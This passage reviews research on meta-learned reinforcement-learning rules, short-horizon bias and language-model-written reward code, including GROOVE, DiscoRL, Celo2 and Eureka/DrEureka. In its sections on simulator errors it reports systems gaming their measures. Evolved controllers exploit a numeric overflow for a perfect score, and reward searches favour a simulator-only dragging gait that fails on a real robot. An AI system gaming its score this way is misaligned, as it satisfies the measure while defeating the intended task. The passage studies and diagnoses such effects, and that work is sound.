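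They also ran the search on five levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand to emphasise chance events and delayed consequences. The resulting rules did better overall than rules learned from 64 random levels. On one game, Asterix, the rules also did better than those learned from 1,024 random levels.

Random levels are inefficient because the difficulties most useful for training an update rule are rare among them. Randomly placed walls seldom form a maze, for example, whereas a designer can include one deliberately. If one random level in 50 contains some useful difficulty, a set of 64 levels will include just over one such level on average, and the chance that it includes none is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%.

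### Algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues wanted the search to find informative levels without a designer. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work, because impossible levels score lowest of all. A better guide is regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. The best achievable result is usually unknown, so they replaced it with the result of a hand-designed algorithm:

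algorithmic regret = V(A2C) − V(learned rule),

where V is the return of an agent at the end of its training on that level. The table uses invented scores to compare this with regret against the best possible policy.

| Level | Best policy | A2C | Learned rule | Regret against best policy | Algorithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Learnable, but the rule does badly | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
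| Enormous maze | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret against the best policy is highest for the enormous maze, where no agent makes progress in the time available, whereas algorithmic regret is highest for the second level, where A2C's success shows that an agent can learn the task.

To test the measure, Jackson and colleagues trained LPG, ranked 10,000 new levels by algorithmic regret, and searched for new update rules on the highest-ranked levels. These rules transferred better to MinAtar than rules learned on the same number of random levels. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, because a larger set must include levels with lower regret.

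### Replaying the levels where the rule lags

GROOVE, the full method, keeps choosing levels throughout the search. This approach is called adversarial environment design because it favours levels that expose the learner's weaknesses. Each time GROOVE trains an agent with the learned rule, it also trains one with A2C on the same level and records the regret. It stores up to 4,000 levels. Half the time, it trains the next agent on a stored level, preferring those with high regret, and otherwise it uses a new random level.

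This changes what the outer loop maximises. The earlier formula for J used tasks from a fixed distribution D, whereas GROOVE's distribution shifts as the rule improves. If a difficulty appears in 2% of random levels but in 40% of replays, it appears in 21% of all training. Once the rule matches A2C on those levels, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

On unseen grid levels, GROOVE and LPG did about equally well on the easier half, but GROOVE did better on the harder half. LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher mean score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. If each method were equally likely to win each game, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 times. But the games are not independent tests, because each method's scores all came from the same five learned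 rules.

Both methods remained well below the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari. Jackson and colleagues also compared them on four games from ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, and chose these four because A2C could learn them. GROOVE did better on two, LPG did better on one, and they did equally well on the fourth.

### Why the perfect opponent did worse

In grid worlds, unlike most environments, a program can calculate the best policy exactly. Jackson and colleagues therefore tried GROOVE with true regret, measured against that policy, and it did significantly worse on all four MinAtar games than GROOVE with algorithmic regret. They suggest that because the best policy needs no training time, using it to measure regret leads the search to artificially difficult levels like the enormous maze in the table.

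A further comparison supports this. Replacing A2C with a random agent, an expert agent or PPO lowered performance, though PPO lowered it least. PPO was weaker than A2C on grid worlds, especially difficult ones, so it missed some useful levels. LPG's formula can also reproduce A2C's updates but not PPO's, so PPO might select levels that LPG cannot solve.

If A2C and the learned rule both fail on a level, its algorithmic regret is zero, so GROOVE will seldom replay it, even if a better rule could have solved it. Algorithmic regret is therefore good for finding where a learned rule lags behind existing algorithms, but less useful for surpassing them.

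### DiscoRL

Jackson and colleagues used only grid worlds because these are fast to simulate. The *disco rl* project page for the *Nature* article *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that used complex games from the start.

The learned network again produces targets, but more of them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, gives the agent's loss in simplified form as

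L = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux],

where D measures the distance between a target and the agent's output. LPG's π̂ was a single number that raised or lowered the probability of one action, whereas here π̂ is a full set of target probabilities. The agent makes one prediction without a fixed meaning for each situation, y(s), and another for each action in that situation, z(s, a). The last term trains two further outputs, including ordinary action values, so people still designed part of the rule. The learned predictions tend to spike before large rewards and contain information about how random the policy will soon be.

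Oh and colleagues ran two main searches. The first used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. The second added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, and produced Disco103. The table combines their list of training environments with the results in *Paper Notes*.

| Benchmark | Used in the search for | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Both rules | 13.86 | Similar |
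| ProcGen | Disco103 only | Better than published methods | Better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Disco103 only | No score given | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Neither | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Neither | Third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Neither | No score given | Close to the best, MuZero |

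The Atari figure, 13.86, is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. According to the summary, no earlier hand-designed rule had scored as high. But the search for Disco57 used the same 57 Atari games, so training new agents on them tests only whether the rule works again under familiar conditions. Disco57's performance on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack is stronger evidence of generality, because their observations and actions differ greatly from Atari's.

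Disco103's search included ProcGen and DMLab-30, so its gains there don't test whether the rule transfers to new environments. On Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search used, the broader search still produced the better rule, with about the same performance on Atari. Oh and colleagues state more generally that performance rises with the number, variety and complexity of training environments and with the amount of experience. *Paper Notes* concludes that toy tasks are not enough for finding rules that work in hard environments.

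Comparing the two rules does not separate the effects of the number of environments, their variety and the scale of the search. Disco103's search used more environments, including new kinds. It also trained 206 agents instead of 128 and used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours instead of 1,024 for 64, almost twice the computation.

### Disco103 with small agents

DiscoRL's published Atari results come from large networks that read images and train for a long time. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained much smaller agents with the frozen Disco103 rule. On the Atari games, these agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of its screen. Each trained for 4 million steps, while agents in the DiscoRL search had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps.

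Gaspard compared Disco103 with the hand-designed Q-learning method DQN and with a rule of his own, also called GREMLIN. He trained GREMLIN with a small version of the DiscoRL search on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table shows scores averaged over five agents. The untrained rule is GREMLIN before the search.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
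|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. It did hardly better than an untrained rule on Breakout, even though that was one of the games used to discover it. A rule that scores well on a game during the search may therefore not work on that game with a different learner and a shorter training run. Gaspard changed the input, the network and the training length together, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. Short training was probably part of the cause, since Disco103 still scored only 327 on Qbert after half a million steps.

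GREMLIN shows a more familiar pattern, in which training on random environments helped on every group of games tested, but much less on games that people had designed. It closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on three groups of training games, and 96% on four new games from the same generator. On the six human-designed tasks, it closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. These results come from a single search of about 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for the best version of Disco57, so a longer search might improve transfer to human-designed games.

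Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the update rule Disco103 on small tasks where one condition could change at a time. In Catch, the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Disco103 kept at least 80% of the best possible performance, on a scale where random play scores zero, when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This robustness depended on a memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule failed with multipliers below 1.

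Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 then led DQN by 0.516 in average normalised score when DQN had a larger store of past experience, which kept supplying examples from before the reversal. With stores of equal size, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and clearing the store at the reversal widened the deficit to 0.315. As with the image classifiers, much of the learned rule's apparent advantage came from the baseline's settings.

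### Partners that learn at the same time

Every environment in the DiscoRL searches had a single learning agent. When a second agent is also learning, the first agent's environment changes as its partner improves. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, under these conditions. In a first comparison on three simple tasks, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in all 24 pairs of runs.

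The main experiments varied how the partner learned. In one condition, the partner co-adapted by learning from the episodes it shared with the agent. In the other, it acted alongside the agent but learned from separate episodes in a copy of the environment, with the same number of updates.

Co-adaptation helped most in wind flocking, where agents fly together and one can shelter the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied the strength of this sheltering and measured the team's average return over all of training.

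| Strength of sheltering | Disco103, co-adapting partner | Disco103, separate learning | MAPPO, co-adapting partner | MAPPO, separate learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Standard | 0.31 | −0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 times standard | 0.30 | −0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Disco103 needed the co-adapting partner, while MAPPO did about as well with either kind and beat Disco103 in every row with both. Luo and Li present the trend as a scaling law, in which separate learning hurts Disco103 more as the agents affect each other more strongly. The trend is consistent across their runs, but the benefit of co-adaptation was already 0.47 with no sheltering, compared with 0.75 at the standard strength. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than sheltering. Partners who learned separately may simply have been less useful teammates.

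In a navigation task, co-adaptation hid a lack of progress and later did some harm. A short training run raised the Disco103 team's return by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The team's improvement had come from the partner and from habits that worked only between the two trained agents.

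After about a million steps, Disco103 slightly outperformed MAPPO in return, both with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones. But Disco103 agents trained with a co-adapting partner reached all the goals in only 46% of attempts with unfamiliar partners, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Separate learning raised Disco103's figure to 56%. Luo and Li think that co-adapting teammates settle into compromises that reduce their distance from the goals without getting both agents there.

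The last task was Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen. With their own partners, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 and Disco103 agents scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO agents averaged 3.0 and Disco103 agents averaged 10.0. Luo and Li take this as evidence that the discovered rule keeps agents more flexible. Co-adaptation seems to have helped here too, since Disco103 agents whose partners had learned separately lost 8.7 points of their initial score with unfamiliar partners, instead of 3.4.

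But untrained agents scored about 13 with the same unfamiliar partners, so training with either method lowered scores. Two of the ten partners followed a competent script, and untrained agents averaged about 64 when paired with one of them, which accounts for nearly all of the 13 points. The scripted cook can evidently make soup with little help if its teammate stays out of the way. MAPPO agents collided with or blocked unfamiliar partners on 28% of steps and Disco103 agents on 13%, so much of Disco103's advantage may come from its agents having learned too little to get in their partners' way.

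## Training runs longer than those used in the outer loop

LPG was optimized for its effect over five policy updates and MetaGenRL for its effect over one, but agents then trained with the finished rules for thousands of updates. Longer runs can make a learned objective fail. The loss that Houthooft and colleagues evolved for Hopper failed before training reached twelve times its original length, and the repaired glucose reward also failed eventually.

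### Why searches use short runs

The most obvious reason to keep training runs short in the outer loop is to save compute. A search may take thousands of outer steps, each of which trains at least one model. With 5,000 outer steps and one model per step, scoring each model after 100 training steps takes 500,000 training steps in total, while scoring each after 20,000 takes 100 million.

Gradient-based searches have two further problems. Calculating how φ affected the final result requires working back through every update, which usually means storing the model's parameters at each one. For a network with a million parameters, 100,000 updates would take up about 400 gigabytes. The gradient also becomes unreliable. If each update magnifies a small change by 10%, a hundred updates magnify it almost 14,000 times, and if each shrinks it by 10%, the change almost disappears. According to *How Should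 We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), researchers usually cut the calculation short to avoid this, which biases the search.

A search may therefore train each model only briefly, or train it at full length but evaluate the objective over a few updates at a time. In both cases, the objective's score includes what it achieves before the cut-off but not what it makes possible later, so time spent exploring only lowers the score.

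### Small steps win early

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. At each step, the learner sees the loss

L̂(θ) = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The target cᵢ is a new random draw each time, centred on the true minimum, 0, with variance σᵢ². This noise imitates training on small random batches of data.

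Two directions are enough to show the problem. The first has curvature 1, starts at 0 and has a target with variance 1. The second has curvature 0.01, starts at 10 and has no noise. With learning rate α, each step changes the variance V of the first coordinate to (1 − α)²V + α² and multiplies the second coordinate by 1 − 0.01α. The table shows the expected loss, leaving out the constant 0.5 that the noisy target adds at every learning rate.

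| Learning rate | Start | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.436 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 for 90 steps, then 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.242 |

The larger rate makes the first coordinate fluctuate more, which adds about 0.17 to the loss, compared with 0.03 for the smaller rate. This increase appears within a few steps. The larger rate also makes faster progress in the second direction, but that benefit builds up slowly, and the larger rate reaches a lower loss than the smaller one only at step 46. A search that compares the two rates at step 10 therefore picks the smaller rate, 0.1, which has the higher loss at step 100.

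A search that could choose any fixed rate would do even worse. The best fixed rate for 10 steps is about 0.01, which hardly moves either coordinate and leaves a loss of 0.491 at step 100. The best fixed rate for 100 steps is about 0.44. The schedule in the last row of the table does better than any fixed rate because dropping the rate late removes most of the jumping and keeps most of the progress.

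Wu and colleagues compared learning-rate and momentum schedules on a 1,000-dimensional problem over 250 steps. Their greedy schedule, which chose the settings at each step that gave the lowest expected loss one step later, ended with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. That last schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

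Wu and colleagues prove that greedy learning rates, which are chosen by looking one step ahead, are the best for any horizon when there is a single noisy direction and no momentum. They are also the best when there is no noise. The bias occurs only when there are both noise and unequal curvatures, which Wu and colleagues consider normal in neural-network training.

### The same bias in neural networks

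To test this on a real network, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on MNIST with the learning rate

α_t = α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β,

and searched for the α₀ and β that gave the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β, which sets how fast the rate falls, was over a hundred times larger for the shortest horizon than for the longest. When they trained networks for 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen at 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule chosen at 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, but even the 1,000-step schedule gave a noticeably worse test error.

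Another experiment, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adjusted the learning rate during training based on the loss five steps ahead. From very different starting values, the rate soon fell so low that training became very slow. Using the same batch of data for all five steps removed the noise, and the rate then rose until training became unstable. Short horizons therefore favour whichever step sizes lower the loss soonest, and whether those are small or large depends largely on the noise.

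In some early trials, an incomplete search got stuck at settings that happened to train networks well. Wu and colleagues warn that a better search method would then produce worse networks. This is a meta-level Goodhart effect even though the task and learner stay the same, because raising the outer score beyond some point makes the resulting settings less useful for long training.

The scale of a learned loss can cause the same problem, because it acts like a learning rate under plain gradient descent. Suppose the learning rate in the two-direction example is fixed at 0.1 and the outer loop chooses between multipliers of 1 and 5. If it scores them at step 10, it picks 1, although 5 is better at step 100. Retuning the learning rate for the longer run would fix this, and the problem wouldn't arise with Adam, which cancels the multiplier.

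Neither remedy is enough if the scale changes during training. A learned loss may flatten as the model improves, which shrinks its gradients and has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Wu and colleagues point out that even a hand-written method can contain a hidden learning-rate schedule. Adagrad, an older relative of Adam, takes smaller steps as its running sum of squared gradients grows. A loss with a hidden schedule fitted to 100 steps would have almost stopped training the model long before step 20,000.

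### Update rules that receive the time remaining

If the best behaviour depends on how much training is left, an update rule could take the amount left as an input. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave LPG two more inputs: n/N, the fraction of training completed, and log N, where N is the total number of steps. They searched for an update rule on random grid worlds with varying training lengths, then used it to train new agents on unseen grid worlds and on Minigrid, another set of grid tasks, over a range of short and long training horizons.

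The time-aware rule gave a higher final return than LPG at every horizon. On one task with rare rewards, it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On another, it kept improving after LPG had levelled off. Agents with a long horizon usually did worse partway through training than agents with a short horizon did at the same step, but they finished higher. They kept their actions random for longer, whereas LPG reduced randomness at the same pace whatever the horizon. Adding a tuned learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference, so the advantage did not come from step size alone.

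A second experiment used Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), which learns a penalty on how far the policy may move in one update. The search used a single game, MinAtar's Space Invaders, with every run lasting 10 million steps. The penalty received n/N as an input but not log N, which was constant. It outperformed PPO and the original LPO on many other tasks, including simulated robots that trained for 50 million steps. Those runs simulated many more copies of the environment in parallel, so the number of updates grew by less than a factor of five. The learned penalty encourages varied actions early in training and discourages them near the end, and its agents often overtook PPO only near the end.

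These rules came from evolution strategies, which score an agent at the end of its full training run. Trial rules were tested in pairs, one with noise added to φ and the other with the same noise subtracted. Both rules in a pair trained agents on the same task, and the search used only which one did better, so tasks with large rewards did not dominate. Jackson and colleagues also trained the time-aware version of LPG with gradients taken through a short window of updates, as in the original LPG. This version had lower returns at all horizons and did not adapt to the horizon. Its update sizes changed with n/N, but in nearly the same way for every N.

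The result doesn't show that gradients themselves caused the failure, because the two searches also differed in what they scored. One scored the end of training, and the other scored the next few updates. Evolution with an equally short window might have failed in the same way, and testing that would separate the two explanations. Either way, information about the time remaining is of little use in a search that never scores what the agent does with it.

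A learned rule that takes the total training length N as an input also depends on that value being correct. If someone extends a run after seeing its results, the rule has been using too small an N from the start and may already have stopped exploring.

### Seeing further without longer gradients

Evolution strategies need no more memory for a long run than for a short one, but in their basic form they update φ only once per run. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) divides the run into short segments and updates φ after each. The method draws new noise for φ in each segment and multiplies the segment's loss by the sum of all the noise since the run began, so an early change to φ gets credit for its later effects. This removes the bias from cutting the run into segments, but not the bias from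 ending it, so a search that uses runs of 2,000 steps still selects for results within 2,000 steps.

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) runs the learner for K updates, continues for some further updates to produce a target, and then adjusts φ so that the first K updates end closer to that target. The gradient passes only through those first K updates. In the two-direction example, the target would lie further along the slow direction. The loss discounts that direction because of its low curvature, but plain distance to the target would not. However, the learner's own updates produce the target, so its quality depends on theirs. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) applies the idea to learned starting weights, so that a model can keep improving when it adapts for longer than it did in the search.

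Another common remedy is to vary the length of the runs, often by drawing it log-uniformly so that each doubling of the length is equally likely. With lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps, half the runs end by step 447 and only 23% pass step 1,000, while every run includes the first 100 steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that restarting from a random network each time wastes computation on early training that the rule already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the point of lowest loss in a run and starts the next run from there 80% of the time. Houthooft and colleagues had repaired their Hopper loss in much the same way.

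### Tests at 10,000 and 50,000 steps

Recent tests of long training mostly use learned optimisers, which replace the update rule but keep the ordinary loss. These tests are indirect evidence about learned losses, but they extend training much further past the length used in the outer loop than the earlier experiments with agents did.

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a learned optimiser on four tiny image-classification tasks, with runs of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 steps. They tested these versions on 17 other tasks for 10,000 steps. The score was the final loss of tuned Adam divided by that of the learned optimiser, averaged over the middle half of the results. Longer training runs improved the score, and the 5,000-step version scored 1.85. VeLO-S, a small version of an earlier learned optimiser, scored 0.34 after training with the same maximum run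 length, so longer runs alone were not enough for a high score.

Celo first learns its update rule, then a separate step-size schedule that takes training progress as an input. On an image task, the schedule adapted to the planned length of the run. But Celo was unstable on a set of much larger tasks. Its schedule still worked there when Adam replaced the learned update rule, although the combination did worse than tuned baselines.

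The next version, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), removed the learned schedule, left the step size to the user, and rescaled every update to a standard size. The search used runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, but the optimiser remained stable when training an image classifier on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in the search. It did better than AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, and reached the final loss of the full-sized VeLO in about half the steps. VeLO's search had included runs of 200,000 steps.

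Celo2 succeeds partly because it doesn't learn the step size or its decay, which a short search gets wrong. These are set separately, and Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates at full length on each task. That search is another outer loop, but it runs at the right horizon and chooses only one number. Since they changed the schedule and the scaling of updates together, the comparison with Celo doesn't show which mattered more.

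Huang and colleagues ran their own 50,000-step tests on ImageNet. They applied ELO to Celo2 and to a simpler optimiser, small_fc, which they also trained on runs that gradually got longer. The table shows the best validation accuracy for two kinds of network, averaged over three seeds.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
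| small_fc, gradually longer runs | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO made a large difference to small_fc and a small one to Celo2, which already coped well with long runs. But besides restarting from saved models, ELO trains the optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one, such as AdamW, and gradually phases out the imitation. Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a small language model. Restarts alone made the search unstable, because the optimiser was exposed to the late stages of training before it could make reliable updates, and the resulting optimiser did poorly. Imitation alone gave a large improvement. Adding restarts improved the results further, and the benefit grew as training went on.

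## Reward code written by language models and scored in simulators

Most of the searches described so far adjust numbers, small networks or short formulas. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write rewards as program code. A language model can read the simulator's source code and use general knowledge, for example that a walking robot should stay upright, so the search doesn't have to start from random formulas. But the search still chooses among rewards by training policies on them in a simulator, and a policy can succeed there in ways that would fail on a real robot.

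### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues set the pattern for this work in 2023 with Eureka. Its language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each. Eureka then scores each policy with a fixed measure of success, such as how often a robot arm presses a button, and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest. For the next round, the language model receives that reward's code, its score and a record of how the value of each of its terms changed during training. The original version trained 80 policies per search, one for each of 16 rewards in five rounds.

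*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round on the button task. All eight candidate rewards ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies trained with them ranged from 0% to 89%.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the feedback with a task in which a four-legged robot balances on a ball. One term in the first reward function added a fixed amount whenever the robot was high enough. After receiving the training record, the language model made this term grow with height and increased the penalty for jerky movement fivefold. The average task score during training rose from 115 to 407.

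### How the loop selects for simulator errors

Simulators only approximate contact, friction and motors. A simulated foot may grip too well, or a simulated motor may deliver a force that would trip the real robot's power protection. A search over reward functions can come to depend on such errors even if no candidate reward refers to them.

Suppose a robot should walk at 2 metres per second, and the language model writes two reward functions. Both reward walking at that speed, but the second also penalises strong motor forces. The policy trained on the first reaches 1.9 metres per second with a gait that works only with the simulator's motors. The second discourages that gait, and its policy reaches 1.7. The loop keeps the first reward function, so the language model writes the next batch from code that has no force penalty. Repeating the training with new random seeds would not reveal the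 problem, because the simulator makes the same errors every time.

Ma and colleagues say they changed Eureka because its search tends to select rewards without safety terms, since overworking the motors or moving unnaturally can raise the simulated score.

Evolutionary searches found such loopholes long before language models wrote rewards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Robert Feldt used evolution in the 1990s to design a controller to brake landing aircraft. Some evolved controllers produced a force so large that the number overflowed. The simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

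A designer who knows about an error can sometimes correct for it in the outer score. In one DrEureka task, a robot hand rotates a cube. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds, so Ma and colleagues capped the speed that counted towards the score at 0.25 radians per second. Without the cap, one false reading of 50 would have counted as much as 200 steps of turning at 0.25.

### DrEureka on a walking robot

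DrEureka extends Eureka by adding safety instructions to the prompt for reward code and by using domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical settings during training so that the policy can't rely on one exact set of values.

In the main test, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote the reward code, and the policies trained only in simulation, with a version of PPO, before running on the robot.

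| Reward | Physics during training | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on robot (m/s) | Distance on robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | Fixed | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Fixed | 1.70 | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Randomised, average of 16 versions | – | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Randomised, best of 16 versions | – | 1.83 | 5.00 |
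| Hand-written | Randomised by hand | – | 1.32 | 4.17 |

Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot learned to drag three feet and its hip along the ground. This gait was faster in simulation, but the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

That reward would have ranked higher under the outer score. The score for each step is exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the speed in metres per second, so a steady speed of 1.83 scores 0.89 per step and a steady 1.70 scores 0.70.

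The two rewards treat posture differently. Eureka's reward is

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (speed of body rotation).

Eureka's reward has no term for height, so it doesn't directly penalise a low torso. DrEureka's reward multiplies five terms, for speed, height, body orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Its height term is exp(−5|h − 0.34|), where h is the height of the torso in metres. If the torso sinks 10 centimetres below 0.34 metres, this term falls to 0.61 and reduces the whole reward by 39%.

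The safety instruction specified the height of 0.34 metres, a level torso, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits, so a person had already described much of the correct gait. The comparison shows the value of that description at least as much as the value of asking for caution.

### Physics ranges from the trained policy

Domain randomisation needs a range for each physical property. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may still depend on the simulator's default settings, and if they are too wide, it may not learn the task at all.

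DrEureka tests the policy trained on the chosen reward by changing one simulator property at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that property. Finding these limits requires no further training. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to randomise, and over what ranges within the limits. The table shows four properties from one of GPT-4's 16 versions.

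| Property | Values tried | Limits from the policy | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |

Both steps helped. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously on the robot, often tripping its power protection, and the average speed was 0.09 metres per second. Policies trained across the full limits averaged 1.43 metres per second. Those trained on random ranges within the limits averaged 0.98, lower than the 1.21 that the same reward achieved without randomisation.

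The limits describe what the policy can tolerate, which may have little to do with how the simulator differs from reality. A policy that depended on one exact friction value would get a narrow friction range, and randomising within that range would do little to remove the dependence. Changing one property at a time can also miss harmful combinations, since a robot might cope with a slippery floor or weak motors but not both.

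### Separating the reward from the simulator

Any policy trained in simulation may do worse on a real robot, whatever its reward. The two runs with fixed physics give a rough estimate of the reward's contribution. The policy trained with DrEureka's reward lost 1.70 − 1.21 = 0.49 metres per second in the move to the robot, and the one trained with Eureka's reward lost all 1.83. If 0.49 is the ordinary loss from moving to a real robot, the other 1.34 lost with Eureka's reward comes from the reward itself. With DrEureka's reward, randomising the physics then recovered 0.45 metres per second.

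This split is approximate. A robot that falls at the start scores zero even if a small correction would have kept it upright, and part of the 0.49 may come from the reward. Ma and colleagues did not train Eureka's reward with randomised physics, so their results don't show whether randomisation alone would have prevented the dragging gait.

No experiment isolated the effect of selection. GPT-4 may omit posture terms from rewards unless asked for them, in which case a reward from the first round might have failed just as badly. A direct test would run policies from every round on the robot. If simulated scores rose across rounds while real scores fell, that would be evidence of a meta-level Goodhart effect. The comparison between prompts also used only one final reward from each.

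DrEureka's reward passed a retraining test. Ma and colleagues froze it and trained new policies under all 16 versions of the physics, with three seeds for each, using the same learning algorithm and simulator. They chose the best version by testing all 16 on the robot, so its figure of 1.83 is probably slightly inflated, and the average of 1.66 is the safer estimate. The best version still matched or beat the hand-designed system on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. However, the hand-designed system had been trained for a range of speeds, and DrEureka for only one.

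### A cube and a yoga ball

On a real robot hand, policies from DrEureka turned the cube by an average of 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the hand-designed policy. They dropped it after 16.3 seconds on average, while the hand-designed policy held it for the full 20. The best DrEureka policy turned it by 9.39 radians without dropping it. Ma and colleagues did not test a reward without safety instructions on the hand, so this task provides little evidence about simulator exploitation.

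In the ball task, the simulator treated the ball as solid and rigid, but the real one was a soft, bouncy yoga ball. The robot still stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 in simulation. Random pushes and varied physics made the simulated runs harder, and in the laboratory a person held a strap to keep the robot within a safe area. Ma and colleagues had told GPT-4 about the difference between the balls when asking it for physics ranges. They had no earlier system for comparison, but the result shows that behavior learned in an inaccurate simulator can transfer to a real robot.

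### Simple choices in BIRD

Other researchers soon extended Eureka's loop with populations of rewards, search trees and video feedback. They tested these methods on different tasks with different language models, which made the results hard to compare. BIRD, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, reimplements 14 methods as settings of one program.

The main comparison covers six of these methods on 21 simulated robot-control tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method on a given benchmark used the same learning algorithm. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained only four policies. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart.

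The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as giving the language model the simulator's source code or asking it to plan before writing. Only four clearly helped:

- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the outer score
- evaluating each policy at the point in training when its own reward was highest

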